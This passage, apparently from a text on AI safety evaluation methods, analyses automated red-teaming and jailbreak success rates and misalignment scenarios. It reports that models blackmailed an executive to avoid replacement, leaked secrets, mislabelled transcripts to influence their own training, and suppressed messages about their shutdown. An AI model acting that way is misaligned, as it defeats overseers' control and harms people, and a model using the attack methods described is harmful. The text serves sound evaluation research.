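Perez and colleagues' generators had one goal, offensive replies. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained generators that take a description of the wanted behaviour as input, so that one trained "investigator" can pursue many goals. The work came partly from Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for examining AI systems. The researchers first collected ordinary prompts and the target's replies, and trained the investigator to guess the prompt from the reply. They then rewarded prompts that made a wanted reply more likely. The objective has three parts:

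R + β₁·H − β₂·C

R is the average log-probability that the target gives the wanted reply, H is the entropy (roughly, the variety) of the investigator's prompts, and C is larger when the prompts look less like natural text. β₁ and β₂ are the weights on variety and naturalness.

Some training runs still collapsed, this time into asking the target to repeat the wanted text. Li and colleagues responded by training in rounds and taking away reward for prompts that earlier rounds would have produced, which pushed later rounds towards other strategies. Varying the strategies matters for measurement as well as for finding failures, because an exact-match test counts a model that repeats an offensive sentence on request the same as one that comes up with the sentence itself, even though the first problem is much less worrying.

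The investigators succeeded on 100% of a subset of AdvBench against Llama 3.1 8B and on 98% against Llama 3.3 70B. The hallucination rate was 85% on prompts that the investigators wrote specifically to cause hallucinations. The 100% is best read as meaning that the investigators could get Llama 3.1 8B to comply with every harmful request in the subset. Such figures depend on how many attempts count as one test.

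Newer auditing tools test models with whole conversations instead of single prompts. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), AI agents converse with the target model, starting from written instructions about what to probe. Anthropic ran it on 14 models with 111 instructions and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse, among other problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), a judge model scores each target on several dimensions, including honesty and refusal, and flags risky conversations for people to review. A Petri score is therefore an average over the chosen instructions and the approaches the auditing agent tried.

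A model's score can also change when the tool changes. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the tests more realistic, so that models would be less likely to notice they were being tested. The Decoder's report on the first version had mentioned that models might notice. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, the more realistic version will give it a higher failure rate. Petri scores should therefore be compared only when they come from the same version.

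Bloom generates scenarios to measure one chosen behaviour at a time. Anthropic released it partly because fixed evaluations take a long time to develop. Gupta and colleagues published results for four behaviours on 16 models, and report that the scores correlate strongly with their own hand labels and reliably separate ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones. These checks support the judge and the rough order of the models, but they don't compare the generated scenarios with real use, so a Bloom rate describes only those scenarios.

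### Fixed and generated tests on the same models

*SSP-Bench* compares the two kinds of test on 24 models. On aiXamine, an existing leaderboard built from fixed tests, the models' safety scores span 14.1 percentage points. On 1,768 generated prompts, they span 47.7 points, from 51.7% safe responses for Llama 3.3 70B to 99.4% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Llama 3.3 70B scored 93.8% on aiXamine.

*SSP-Bench* interprets the result as showing that fixed tests hide large differences in safety. That is one possible explanation, but the generated test also differed from the leaderboard in how the researchers selected prompts, the prompts' topics, which behaviours counted towards the score, and who judged the answers.

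Selecting prompts that split one group of models should also widen the spread of scores among other models. A language model wrote candidate prompts based on documented AI incidents and existing attack collections, and the answers of three small models determined whether the next batch was harder or easier. From 4,656 candidates, the researchers picked a final set, giving the most weight to p(1 − p), where p is the share of models in a separate panel that responded safely. This is highest when half the models fail. To check the effect of selection, the researchers also drew random sets from the same pool. On those, 85% of model pairs differed by more than one point, against 94% on the selected set. Selection therefore seems to explain only a modest part of the separation between models, though this check counts the pairs more than one point apart, not the size of the gaps, and the earlier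 feedback had already shaped the whole pool.

The content of the prompts could matter more. The average failure rate was about 22% on prompts about cyber threats and 8% on hate and harassment, so a set with a different mix of topics would give different scores. Badly labelled prompts are a less likely explanation, because when two annotators checked 200 of the safety prompts, only two prompts moved between safe and unsafe. Most of the annotators' other disagreements were about borderline requests.

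The leaderboard's safety score averages nine tests. Seven measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two use content filters to check its output for harmful language. The nine-test average has almost no rank correlation with the generated test (−0.016), but the average of the seven refusal tests has a correlation of 0.670. Combining the two kinds of test in one score therefore explains much of the disagreement about which models are safest.

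It does not seem to explain the wider spread. The Qwen 3.5 models are at the bottom of the leaderboard, at about 85 to 87%, yet are among the safest on the generated prompts. They scored only about 42% on one of the content-filter tests, which alone takes more than six points off a nine-test average. Part of the leaderboard's 14.1-point spread thus comes from the content filters, and without them the spread might well be smaller. (The explanation in *SSP-Bench* for the 42% is that models which refuse give the filters little to flag. This is puzzling, because output with nothing to flag would normally count as safe.)

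The judge may account for more of the gap than anything else. When a second judge, Llama Guard 4, scored 20 of the models on the generated prompts, the share of responses rated safe ranged from 75.5% to 100% across models, a spread of about 25 points. Switching judges would therefore remove some 23 of the 34 extra points. That figure probably overstates the first judge's contribution, because Llama Guard 4 has no category for some of the harms in the prompts, such as manipulation, and so misses real failures. The first judge's results are also inconsistent, with 85.5% of Gemma-3-27B's responses rated safe in the main results but 13.5% in the comparison of the two judges.

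The generated prompts probably separate these models better than the leaderboard does, but the extra spread could be closer to 10 points than to 34. An evaluator could check this by grading the answers to both sets of prompts with the same judge, comparing only refusal tests, matching the topics, and using a random sample of the generated prompts.

### Baselines and a second generator

If a modified input leads to harm, the evaluator still needs to check whether the original would have too. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, built this check into AutoElicit, a search method for computer-use agents, models that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. AutoElicit starts from an ordinary task and makes the instruction slightly more ambiguous while keeping it harmless, then revises the wording up to ten times based on what the agent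 does. In one case, a user wanted an account with restricted access, and the agent changed the login settings for the whole system.

The researchers ran each original task five times and, for Claude 4.5 Haiku and OpenAI's Operator, kept only tasks in which no run caused harm. On operating system tasks, the search found harmful behavior from 72.5% of starting points with Haiku and 81.6% with Operator. For Claude 4.5 Opus, which was more expensive to run, they used a random sample of starting points without this filter, and the search succeeded from 85.0% of them. Opus's higher rate may mean that it is easier to lead into harm, but some of its failures could also come from tasks that cause harm even with their original wording.

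Five runs without damage are a fairly weak baseline. An agent that causes damage in 10% of runs on an unmodified task has a 59% chance of passing all five. Ten more runs of the same task, without any rewording, would then have a 65% chance of producing damage at least once. A fairer control would run the original task as many times as the search runs its modified versions.

A baseline also can't correct for the automatic evaluator's errors. When GPT-5 revised the instructions for the 30 most severe starting points for operating-system tasks, the evaluator counted 93.3% as successes against Opus. After people checked the results, the rate fell to 56.7%.

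Conversations need a different baseline because there is no original input to rerun. Perez and colleagues had Gopher play a user who tries to provoke the chatbot and, for comparison, a user who doesn't. When the user tried to provoke the chatbot, offensive replies tended to become more common as the conversation went on. The neutral conversations help an evaluator tell how much of such a rise comes from provocation and how much from length.

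If developers train a model on the failures that one generator found, the failure rate measured with that generator will fall, even if the model has only learned to handle that generator's style of question. An evaluator can test for this by keeping a second generator out of development and using it only at the end, as machine-learning researchers do with test data.

The choice of generator can change which model looks safer. Jones and colleagues took 117 instructions that had led to harm, 50 from searches against Haiku and 67 from searches against Opus, and ran each three times on other agents. Two of these show the problem clearly:

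| Agent | At least one failure, instructions found on Haiku | At least one failure, instructions found on Opus |
|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 20.0% | 50.7% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 42.0% | 44.8% |

An evaluator who used only the Haiku instructions would conclude that EvoCUA-8B is much safer. With the Opus instructions, its failure rate is slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

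The second generator has to differ enough from the first. *SSP-Bench* replaced the three small models that guided generation with three stronger ones and got almost the same ranking (a correlation of 0.928). This suggests that the choice of those three models mattered little, but the rest of the pipeline, including the model that wrote the prompts, stayed the same. In the DeepMind study, the large and small versions of Gopher gave similar zero-shot rates of 3.7% and 4.3%, as one might expect from two models of the same family given the same opening line. Human adversaries found different things, and their conversations lacked 37 of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies to Gopher's questions. A good second generator would use another model family, other instructions and preferably other source material.

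### From a generator's rate to a rate in ordinary use

Yu and colleagues weighted fixed benchmarks by real use. The same weighting can sometimes turn a model's failure rate on generated tests into an estimate of its failure rate in real use. Let r_c be the failure rate in category c, g_c the category's share of the generated tests, and u_c its share of real requests. The raw rate is the sum of g_c · r_c over all categories, and the estimate for real use is the sum of u_c · r_c. Giving each test in category c the weight u_c / g_c produces the same estimate.

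In *SSP-Bench*, DeepSeek-R1 gave unsafe responses to 65.6% of the prompts about cyber threats and 12.7% of those about hate and harassment. Suppose a generator writes 500 prompts of each kind and the model responds unsafely at these rates, but in a company's logs, 10% of the real requests in these two categories are about cyber threats and 90% are about hate and harassment.

| Category | Failures in 500 tests | Failure rate | Share of real requests | Weight per test | Contribution to the estimate |
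|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber threats | 328 | 65.6% | 10% | 0.2 | 6.6 points |
| Hate and harassment | 63 | 12.7% | 90% | 1.8 | 11.4 points |
| Both | 391 of 1,000 | 39.1% | 100% | | 18.0% |

The generator's rate of 39.1% becomes 18.0%. If the two categories together make up 0.2% of all conversations, and each of those conversations contains one request, the company should expect about 36 unsafe responses from them per 100,000 conversations. Failures on other topics would add to that number.

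Weighting cannot make up for a category that the generator never covers, and a category with few tests makes the estimate unreliable. If the generator had written 990 cyber prompts and ten hate prompts, those ten would carry 90% of the weight. The estimate would be 18%, with a standard error of more than nine percentage points.

Weighting also relies on the model failing about as often on test prompts as on real ones in the same category, which is even more doubtful after a search than for a benchmark. The DeepMind generators all worked with the same opening line about questions to ask someone, yet the failure rates on their questions ranged from 3.7% to 42.3%. Weighting by broad topic can't bring 42.3% down to 3.7%. The evaluator would have to make questions about invisibility a separate category and find out how often real users ask them.

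In principle, an evaluator could avoid categories by weighting each prompt by its probability in real use divided by its probability under the generator. A language model can supply the probability under the generator, but nobody knows how likely a particular sentence is in real use. The weights would also vary so much that a few prompts could determine the whole estimate.

Reweighting helps even less when a search revises each prompt until it succeeds. AutoElicit's 72.5% is the share of starting points from which its search reached harm, so it doesn't measure the failure rate for a typical instruction. Weighting it by how common the starting tasks are would estimate how often a search can reach harm from a task that people give their agents, which could interest a security team. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, the evaluator needs a fresh sample of real or realistic requests. The search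 results can still make that sample more efficient by showing which categories to sample more heavily. Because the evaluator knows the sampling shares exactly, the results can then be weighted to match real use.

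## How many attempts count as one test

AutoElicit may revise an instruction up to ten times, and all those attempts count as one test. Evaluators with a fixed set of prompts also count several attempts as one test when they report a best-of-K rate instead of a one-shot rate. The number of attempts, K, can change a failure rate enormously, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code.

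### From one attempt to K attempts

Suppose a model answers one particular prompt harmfully with probability p. A single attempt is harmless with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K are harmless with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, at least one harmful answer occurs about 98% of the time.

For a set of prompts, the one-shot rate is the average of p, each prompt's chance of failing on one attempt, and the best-of-K rate is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^K. An evaluator who puts the one-shot rate into the formula as p assumes that every prompt is equally likely to fail. A one-shot rate of 1% gives a best-of-392 rate of 98% if every prompt fails 1% of the time, but only 1% if one prompt in a hundred always fails and the rest never do. The formula also doesn't apply to a search that learns from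 each attempt, because p then changes between attempts.

The same name can also refer to different rates. Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of prompts on which at least one attack template succeeds, and others use it for the success rate of the single best template. If two templates each succeed on a different half of the prompts, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

### The comparison of 89% with 31%

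The mismatched rates of 89% and 31% come from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues on Llama 2 13B Chat. For the 89%, the researchers sampled eight responses to each prompt at each of 49 decoding settings, which control how the model picks each next token. A scoring model selected the most promising of these 392 responses, and a judge decided whether it was harmful. The rival attack, which produced the 31%, optimised each prompt over 500 steps, and the researchers tested only the final version. Chouldechova and colleagues say that testing 392 of the 500 versions would have been a closer comparison.

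They then reran the experiment to see how much the decoding settings contributed, sampling 49 responses to each of the same 100 prompts at every setting. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% at most settings and changed only at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from counting the best of many varied responses. The settings may still matter for some models, since the one-shot rate of the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat rose more clearly with temperature.

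### Why temperature raises the best-of-K rate

Temperature sets how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so it gives nearly the same answer every time, and each prompt's failure probability is close to 0 or 1. At higher temperatures, the model sometimes refuses prompts that always failed before, and occasionally fails on some that never did. The failure probabilities spread out between 0 and 1, but their mean may hardly change.

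An invented set of 100 prompts shows the effect:

| Temperature | Failure probability, 20 prompts | Failure probability, other 80 prompts | One-shot rate | Best-of-49 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| High | 76% | 6% | 20% | 96% |

The 20 prompts that became less reliable still fail at least once in 49 attempts. The other 80 went from never failing to failing at least once about 95% of the time.

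In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small models, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose label changed between the five runs rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Yet full compliance across the four models was lowest at temperature 1 (3.0%), perhaps because the answers became less coherent. Even at temperature 0, labels changed for 5 to 12% of prompts, which Larsen attributes to hardware rounding differences and an inconsistent judge.

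Larsen concludes that tests with a single output per prompt are unreliable, which is true for an individual prompt. The average over a large set is still an unbiased, though noisier, estimate of the one-shot rate, but it doesn't show how fast the rate would grow with more attempts. That growth probably differs by topic. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 copyright prompts got inconsistent labels (fewer than 16 of 20 answers agreed), compared with none of the 15 self-harm prompts.

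A harmful answer that appeared once in many attempts may also be hard to reproduce. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) studied attacks that try many random variations of a prompt, and sampled 100 new answers to each prompt that had already produced a harmful one. It found that, at temperature 1, text prompts worked again only about 30% of the time on average. An evaluator who wants the failure rate of a particular prompt therefore needs to sample new answers and leave the original harmful answer out of the count.

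### Resampling as a baseline

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 17 attacks, gives its baseline fewer attempts than its attacks, as the AutoElicit study does. An attack succeeds on a request if any of roughly 50 attempts works, but the baseline is a single response to the plain request. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline success rate was 31% and the best attack's was 88%.

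Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to that model 50 times each at temperature 2.0. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one response as harmful. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable. A judge's false positives also accumulate over 50 attempts, and many of the 160 requests were not harmful, which inflates both figures. Still, most of the other attacks scored below 60% on this model, so there is little reason to think they beat plain repetition.

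Chouldechova and colleagues want every paper that reports a best-of-K rate for a new attack to include this baseline, with the same K. They suggest randomly perturbing the prompt as a stronger baseline.

### Rankings that reverse as K grows

More attempts can also change which model looks safer. Suppose two hypothetical models receive the same 100 harmful requests. Model A answers each of ten requests harmfully 80% of the time and never answers the other 90 harmfully. Model B answers each request harmfully 2% of the time.

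| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 18.3% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 86.7% |

Model A looks four times as bad as model B on one attempt, but B looks almost nine times as bad as A on 100 attempts. Both rankings are valid, since A produces more harmful answers overall and B will eventually give a persistent user almost anything.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini using 159 HarmBench requests and found that the ranking of the attacks reversed as the number of attempts grew. Random changes to the text succeeded less often on a single attempt than prompts from a trained attack model, but had overtaken them by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and the attack model's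 prompts on 75.2%.

### Which K answers which question

For a user who asks once, the relevant figure is the one-shot rate, measured with the product's actual temperature and system prompt. If users often press "regenerate", a K of two or three may describe their use better.

A persistent attacker calls for a best-of-K rate, with K set to the number of attempts the attacker could plausibly make. Nobody knows that number exactly, so a curve of the rate against K is more useful than a single point. An evaluator who keeps every output can calculate much of the curve from one experiment. If c of the n outputs for a prompt are harmful, then for any K up to n, the estimated chance of at least one failure in K attempts is

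1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K outputs from n. Three harmful outputs in 100, for instance, give an estimate of 27.3% for ten attempts.

Estimating the chance of at least one failure in K attempts is harder when K is larger than n. Substituting each prompt's observed rate, c/n, for p in 1 − (1 − p)^K can give an estimate that is far too low. For example, a prompt that fails on average once in 500 attempts has an 82% chance of showing no failures in 100. The formula then gives it no chance of ever failing, although its chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts is about 86%. When Feng and colleagues used this method to predict 1,000-attempt rates from 100 attempts, the average error was 12 percentage points. For the random text changes above, the prediction was 77.2% and the true figure was 92.6%.

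Their own method assumes that failure probabilities across prompts follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimates the curve's shape from the data. The share of prompts that have not yet failed then shrinks roughly in proportion to K^(−α), where α is small if many prompts have probabilities very close to zero. (One passage of the paper links a small α to fast growth, but the formula implies the opposite.) To extrapolate from n attempts to K, they use

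best-of-K rate ≈ 1 − (1 − best-of-n rate) × (n/K)^α.

If 60% of prompts have failed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the estimate for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.50, or about 80%. Using this formula reduced the average error to 1.7 points, and the largest error was about 6 points. The assumption could fail at much larger K, because the formula approaches 100% even if the model would never answer some of the prompts.

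The slow growth comes from the mixture of prompts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that for any single prompt, the negative logarithm of the success rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts. When the success rate is averaged over a set of prompts, its negative logarithm falls much more slowly, as a power law, because the set contains many prompts with tiny one-shot rates. Two sets with the same average one-shot rate can therefore have very different curves.

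A deployment with millions of queries is different because the queries come from many people asking different things. If the harms add up, the developer should multiply the one-shot rate by the number of queries. A rate of one in a million gives an expected five failures in five million queries. If a single failure would be a disaster, the developer should instead calculate the chance of at least one, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − p_i) over all the queries, where p_i is the chance of failure on query i. In this example, the chance of at least one failure is over 99%.

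Evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, too few to observe such rare failures directly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly researchers at Anthropic, try to get around this by measuring how probable a harmful output is for each query, even when none appears. They take the ten highest probabilities, apply the transformation −log(−log p), and fit a straight line against the logarithm of how rare such queries are. They then extend the line to forecast the highest probability in a larger sample. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

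That precision is enough to warn a developer, but not to state a failure rate. The method also assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword. This takes less compute than checking whether sampled answers are useful, but it is only a proxy for that check.

### Comparing attacks under a shared budget

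An evaluator can compare attacks fairly by giving each one the same number of attempts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) did this for 11 attacks, with a budget of up to 100 calls to the target model per request. Every response the target generates counts as one call, including refusals, blocked responses and any warm-up responses an attack needs. Several responses returned together count separately. The test stops at the first success, and the paper reports the whole curve of success rate against budget.

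Averaged over five target models and the 100 requests in a benchmark called JailbreakBench, the success rates of five attack types were:

| Attack type | 1 call | 5 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a language model, with nested scenarios | 40.4% | 83.8% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Tree search | 16.4% | 36.4% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Random perturbation | 9.2% | 27.2% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
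| Search for diverse prompts | 2.2% | 24.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| Step-by-step refinement | 0.8% | 29.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

The same attack leads at every budget, but the order below it changes a lot. Among the eight attacks with a full curve, step-by-step refinement rises from eighth place at one call to third at five, then falls to sixth at 100. Random perturbation ties with tree search at 30 calls and is ahead of it at 100.

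The main example of a reversal in He and colleagues' paper comes from HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B. With five calls, tree search succeeds on 60.5% of requests and random perturbation on 43.5%. With 100 calls, random perturbation leads by 96.0% to 91.5%. The second gap is nine requests out of 200 and could be chance, as the paper's caution about small differences suggests. The reversal that Feng and colleagues measured is more convincing.

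Simple attacks did well under equal budgets. A set of eight fixed templates succeeded on an average of 90.7% of HarmBench requests with at most eight calls per request, while random perturbation reached 81.3% with 100 calls. In a separate test with 20 calls and a different judge, random perturbation was much less successful against newer commercial models, at 7% for GPT-5 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

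The budget counts only calls to the target model. He and colleagues count calls to the attacker's own language model separately, and exclude calls to judges and prompt filters from both counts. They don't measure tokens, prices or the work of writing templates, and they don't test multi-turn conversations. Leaving attacker calls out of the budget favours the leading attack. It needed a budget of only one target call to succeed on 60% of JailbreakBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B, but made about 17 calls to the attacker's model on average. Step-by-step refinement needed a budget of 13 target calls and made about seven attacker calls, so adding both kinds of call together would nearly close the gap or even reverse it.

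All the target models ran at temperature 0, so the curves mostly show what an attack gains by changing the prompt, not what an attacker could gain by resending the same prompt to a product that runs at a higher temperature.

It is sensible to measure an attacker's budget in calls to the target when the target is a commercial model, because the provider can limit the number of requests or suspend an account. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can call it as often as their hardware allows, so total computation probably describes the attacker's limits better.

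## The prompt and scenario given to the target model

Rewriting the target prompt can change a failure rate as much as allowing more attempts can. Evaluators who test AI agents can rewrite a lot, because they usually invent a whole workplace for the model to act in.

The best-known example is the blackmail scenario in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). The system prompt gives the model the role of "Alex", an assistant that oversees email at a fictional company, and the goal of serving American interests. Alex can read all the company's emails and send its own without human approval. Among the routine emails are some revealing that the company is adopting a more global strategy, that an executive named Kyle will replace Alex later that day with a model that shares this strategy, and that Kyle is having an affair. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle 96% of the time,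 GPT-4o 15% and Llama 4 Maverick never.

### How each part of the prompt can change the rate

Tools and permissions determine which failures are possible, since a model without access to email can't email a threat. The rest of the prompt and scenario mostly affects how often those failures occur.

The goal stated in the prompt can greatly affect how often a model behaves harmfully. In a second scenario, where the model could leak a military contractor's blueprints to a competitor, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight goals, each in conflict with the company's plans. The model leaked the blueprints 2% of the time when its goal was to put ethical principles first, and 84% of the time when its goal was individual autonomy. Explicit prohibitions reduce harmful behavior but don't eliminate it. Adding three lines, including bans on using personal affairs as leverage and on disclosing confidential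 information, cut Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37% and its leak rate from 96% to 75%.

A prompt may also describe the consequences of the model's answer. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to label 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". One sentence in the prompt stated which label would mark a transcript as a negative example for training future models. With the same transcripts and labelling rule, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls when the sentence named "non-compliant", compared with 3.3% when it named "compliant".

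Few studies isolate a single sentence like this. Most scenarios differ in many ways, so evaluators have to vary the parts of a prompt systematically to learn which ones matter.

### Twelve factors in eleven environments

The largest attempt to do so comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 environments, some of them variants of one scenario, in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that picks Slack messages for a chief executive could leave out a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a spam filter could mark a security alert about an AI as spam. The researchers call this unsanctioned behaviour rather than misalignment, because much of it is fairly benign and could have innocent causes.

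The researchers varied 12 factors, choosing each value randomly and independently, and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. Six of the factors are "strategic", meaning that they should matter to an agent that pursues goals and weighs the consequences of its actions. The researchers say this division is a judgement call.

| Factor | What varied | Effect on unsanctioned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
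| Goal instruction (strategic) | Whether the system prompt states a goal | Among the four largest |
| Goal conflict (strategic) | Whether people's plans conflict with the model's goal | Among the four largest |
| Threat (strategic) | Replacement, a milder threat, or none | Less consistent |
| Oversight (strategic) | Whether a person will review the model's actions | Weak and inconsistent |
| Efficacy (strategic) | Whether the action would achieve its purpose | Small |
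| Reasoning privacy (strategic) | Whether people can supposedly read the model's reasoning | Less consistent |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | From encouraging creativity to forbidding deception and sabotage | Among the four largest |
| Independence instruction | From acting alone to deferring to people | Among the four largest |
| Reasoning instruction | How to think about the task | Not among the largest |
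| Filler | Amount of irrelevant material | Up for Anthropic's models, down for Meta's |
| Date | July 2024 to April 2026 | No consistent direction |
| Reasoning tag | The label placed around the model's reasoning | Very small |

To separate the factors, the researchers fitted a logistic regression:

P(failure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

F₁ to F₁₂ are the values of the factors, each c is the fitted effect of one factor, and b is a baseline for the model and environment. The effects add up inside the exponential, so they multiply the odds of failure, which are the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure. An odds ratio is the odds after a change divided by the odds before it.

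A rise from 1% to 2% takes the odds from 1:99 to 2:98, an odds ratio of about 2. The odds ratio is also about 2 for a rise from 33% to 50% (roughly 1:2 to 1:1) and for a rise from 96% to 98%. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% both add four percentage points, but their odds ratios are 5.2 and 1.2. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios because the change from 1% to 5% is much more informative about a factor's influence than the change from 50% to 54%. Predicting the amount of harm also requires the starting rate, because doubling the odds adds about 10 failures per 1,000 runs if the rate was 1% and about 170 if it was 33%.

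The study's main question was whether the six strategic factors explain behaviour better than the other six. The researchers measured how much the strategic factors improved predictions of behaviour when added alone and when added after the other six, averaged the two gains, and divided by the gain from all 12. The result was slightly over one half on average, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. They found no clear trend as models become more capable, and they say it is unclear whether one half is a lot. For evaluators, this means ordinary instructions about caution and independence, which test designers often include without much thought, can matter about as much as the dramatic parts of the plot.

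Goal instructions and goal conflicts raised the failure rate in 92% of the cases where they had a clear effect. More capable models also tended to be more sensitive to goal conflict, but the clearest case has an innocent explanation. In an environment where a user asks the model to send an urgent email about a purchase of computer chips, the Claude 4.5 models almost never failed without a goal conflict. When there was a conflict, they often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email, which counted as a failure.

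A single overall rate can also mislead. In the study's raw counts, GPT-5 failed in 678 of 7,557 runs, or 9.0%. All 678 failures came from one environment, which the researchers sampled more heavily than the others. If every environment counted equally, GPT-5's rate would be 2.7%. The researchers also think some failures in that environment reflect confusion about the task.

Odds ratios also help readers interpret Anthropic's results. In one version of the blackmail scenario, the company still replaces the model, but the model has no assigned goal and its replacement has the same priorities.

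| Model | Blackmail, threat alone | Blackmail, threat and goal conflict | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 86% | 96% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% | 79% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 79% | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 65% | about 180 |

Opus 4's rate rose by fewer percentage points than DeepSeek-R1's, but its odds rose by a factor twice as large. The figure for Sonnet 3.7 is very imprecise because it depends on a single case of blackmail in 100 runs. None of the ratios can be attributed to the goal conflict alone, because Anthropic added the goal instruction at the same time.

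### How tuning a scenario creates false effects

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their environments. They had to modify the environments until some appeared, and they believe this is common in misalignment research. It creates a problem they call circular analysis. Suppose an evaluator writes a scenario that threatens the model, sees no failures, and changes other details until the model fails. The evaluator then removes the threat, and the failure rate drops. This doesn't show that the threat caused the failures, because the rate would probably have dropped even if the threat had no effect. The evaluator picked that exact text because its failure rate was unusually high, and a changed text will tend to have a less unusual rate. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

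An invented example shows how large the error can be. In it, the threat has no effect, and failures depend on accidents of wording. Each text has a 5% chance of being a trigger, on which the model fails 40% of the time. The model fails 1% of the time on all other texts, so its average failure rate is about 3% with or without the threat.

The evaluator writes drafts that contain the threat, runs each one 20 times, and keeps the first that produces at least five failures. About 78% of the drafts produce no failures, and the evaluator needs an average of 21 drafts to find one to keep. The kept draft is almost certainly a trigger. The evaluator then deletes the threat. Suppose this edit preserves the accident of wording and its 40% failure rate half the time, and otherwise in effect produces a new text with an average failure rate of 3%. The expected failure rate after the deletion is 0.5 × 40%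 + 0.5 × 3%, or 21.5%.

| Version used for tuning | Rate with threat | Rate without threat | Apparent effect of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the threat | 40% | 21.5% | Multiplies the odds by 2.4 |
| Without the threat | 21.5% | 40% | Divides the odds by 2.4 |
| Both, ten runs each | 32% | 32% | None |

An evaluator who tuned the scenario without the threat and then added the threat would conclude that threats make the model safer. Running the same two texts more times would not reveal either mistake, because the model's rates of harmful behavior on those texts really do differ.

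Järviniemi and colleagues' main safeguard works like the last row of the table. When they changed an environment to produce more failures, they tested the change on random combinations of the 12 factors and looked for an increase in the average failure rate. They also chose the models for these tests at random to avoid tailoring the environments to one model. This safeguard removes the bias only on average. In the invented example, 43% of the drafts kept under the last row are triggers in just one of their two versions, so a single scenario could still show a failure rate of 40% in one version and 1% in the other. An evaluator therefore needs several different scenarios, and Järviniemi and colleagues consider it a major limit on their evidence that they had few essentially different environments.

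Anthropic's study lacks this protection. Its researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave, and later compared the result with a control version that contained neither a threat nor a goal conflict. No model blackmailed anyone in the control. Anthropic concludes that threats and goal conflicts caused the behaviour, but regression to the mean could account for part of the drop, though probably not most of it. Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86% of runs after Anthropic had removed the goal and rewritten the reason for the replacement, so the behaviour didn't depend on one text that happened to produce a high rate. Evidence from Järviniemi and colleagues, which is better protected against regression to the mean, also suggests that goal conflict has an effect, but the evidence on threats is weaker.

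With little extra work, an evaluator could also edit something irrelevant, such as the date or a routine email, and measure how much the rate changes. If an irrelevant edit of similar length lowers the rate as much as removing the threat does, the evaluator has learned little about the effect of the threat.

### What a tuned scenario can prove

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticize research on scheming by AI models more broadly, comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Those attempts collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. In their view, those studying AI models may likewise be writing scenarios that lead the model to the behaviour they are looking for.

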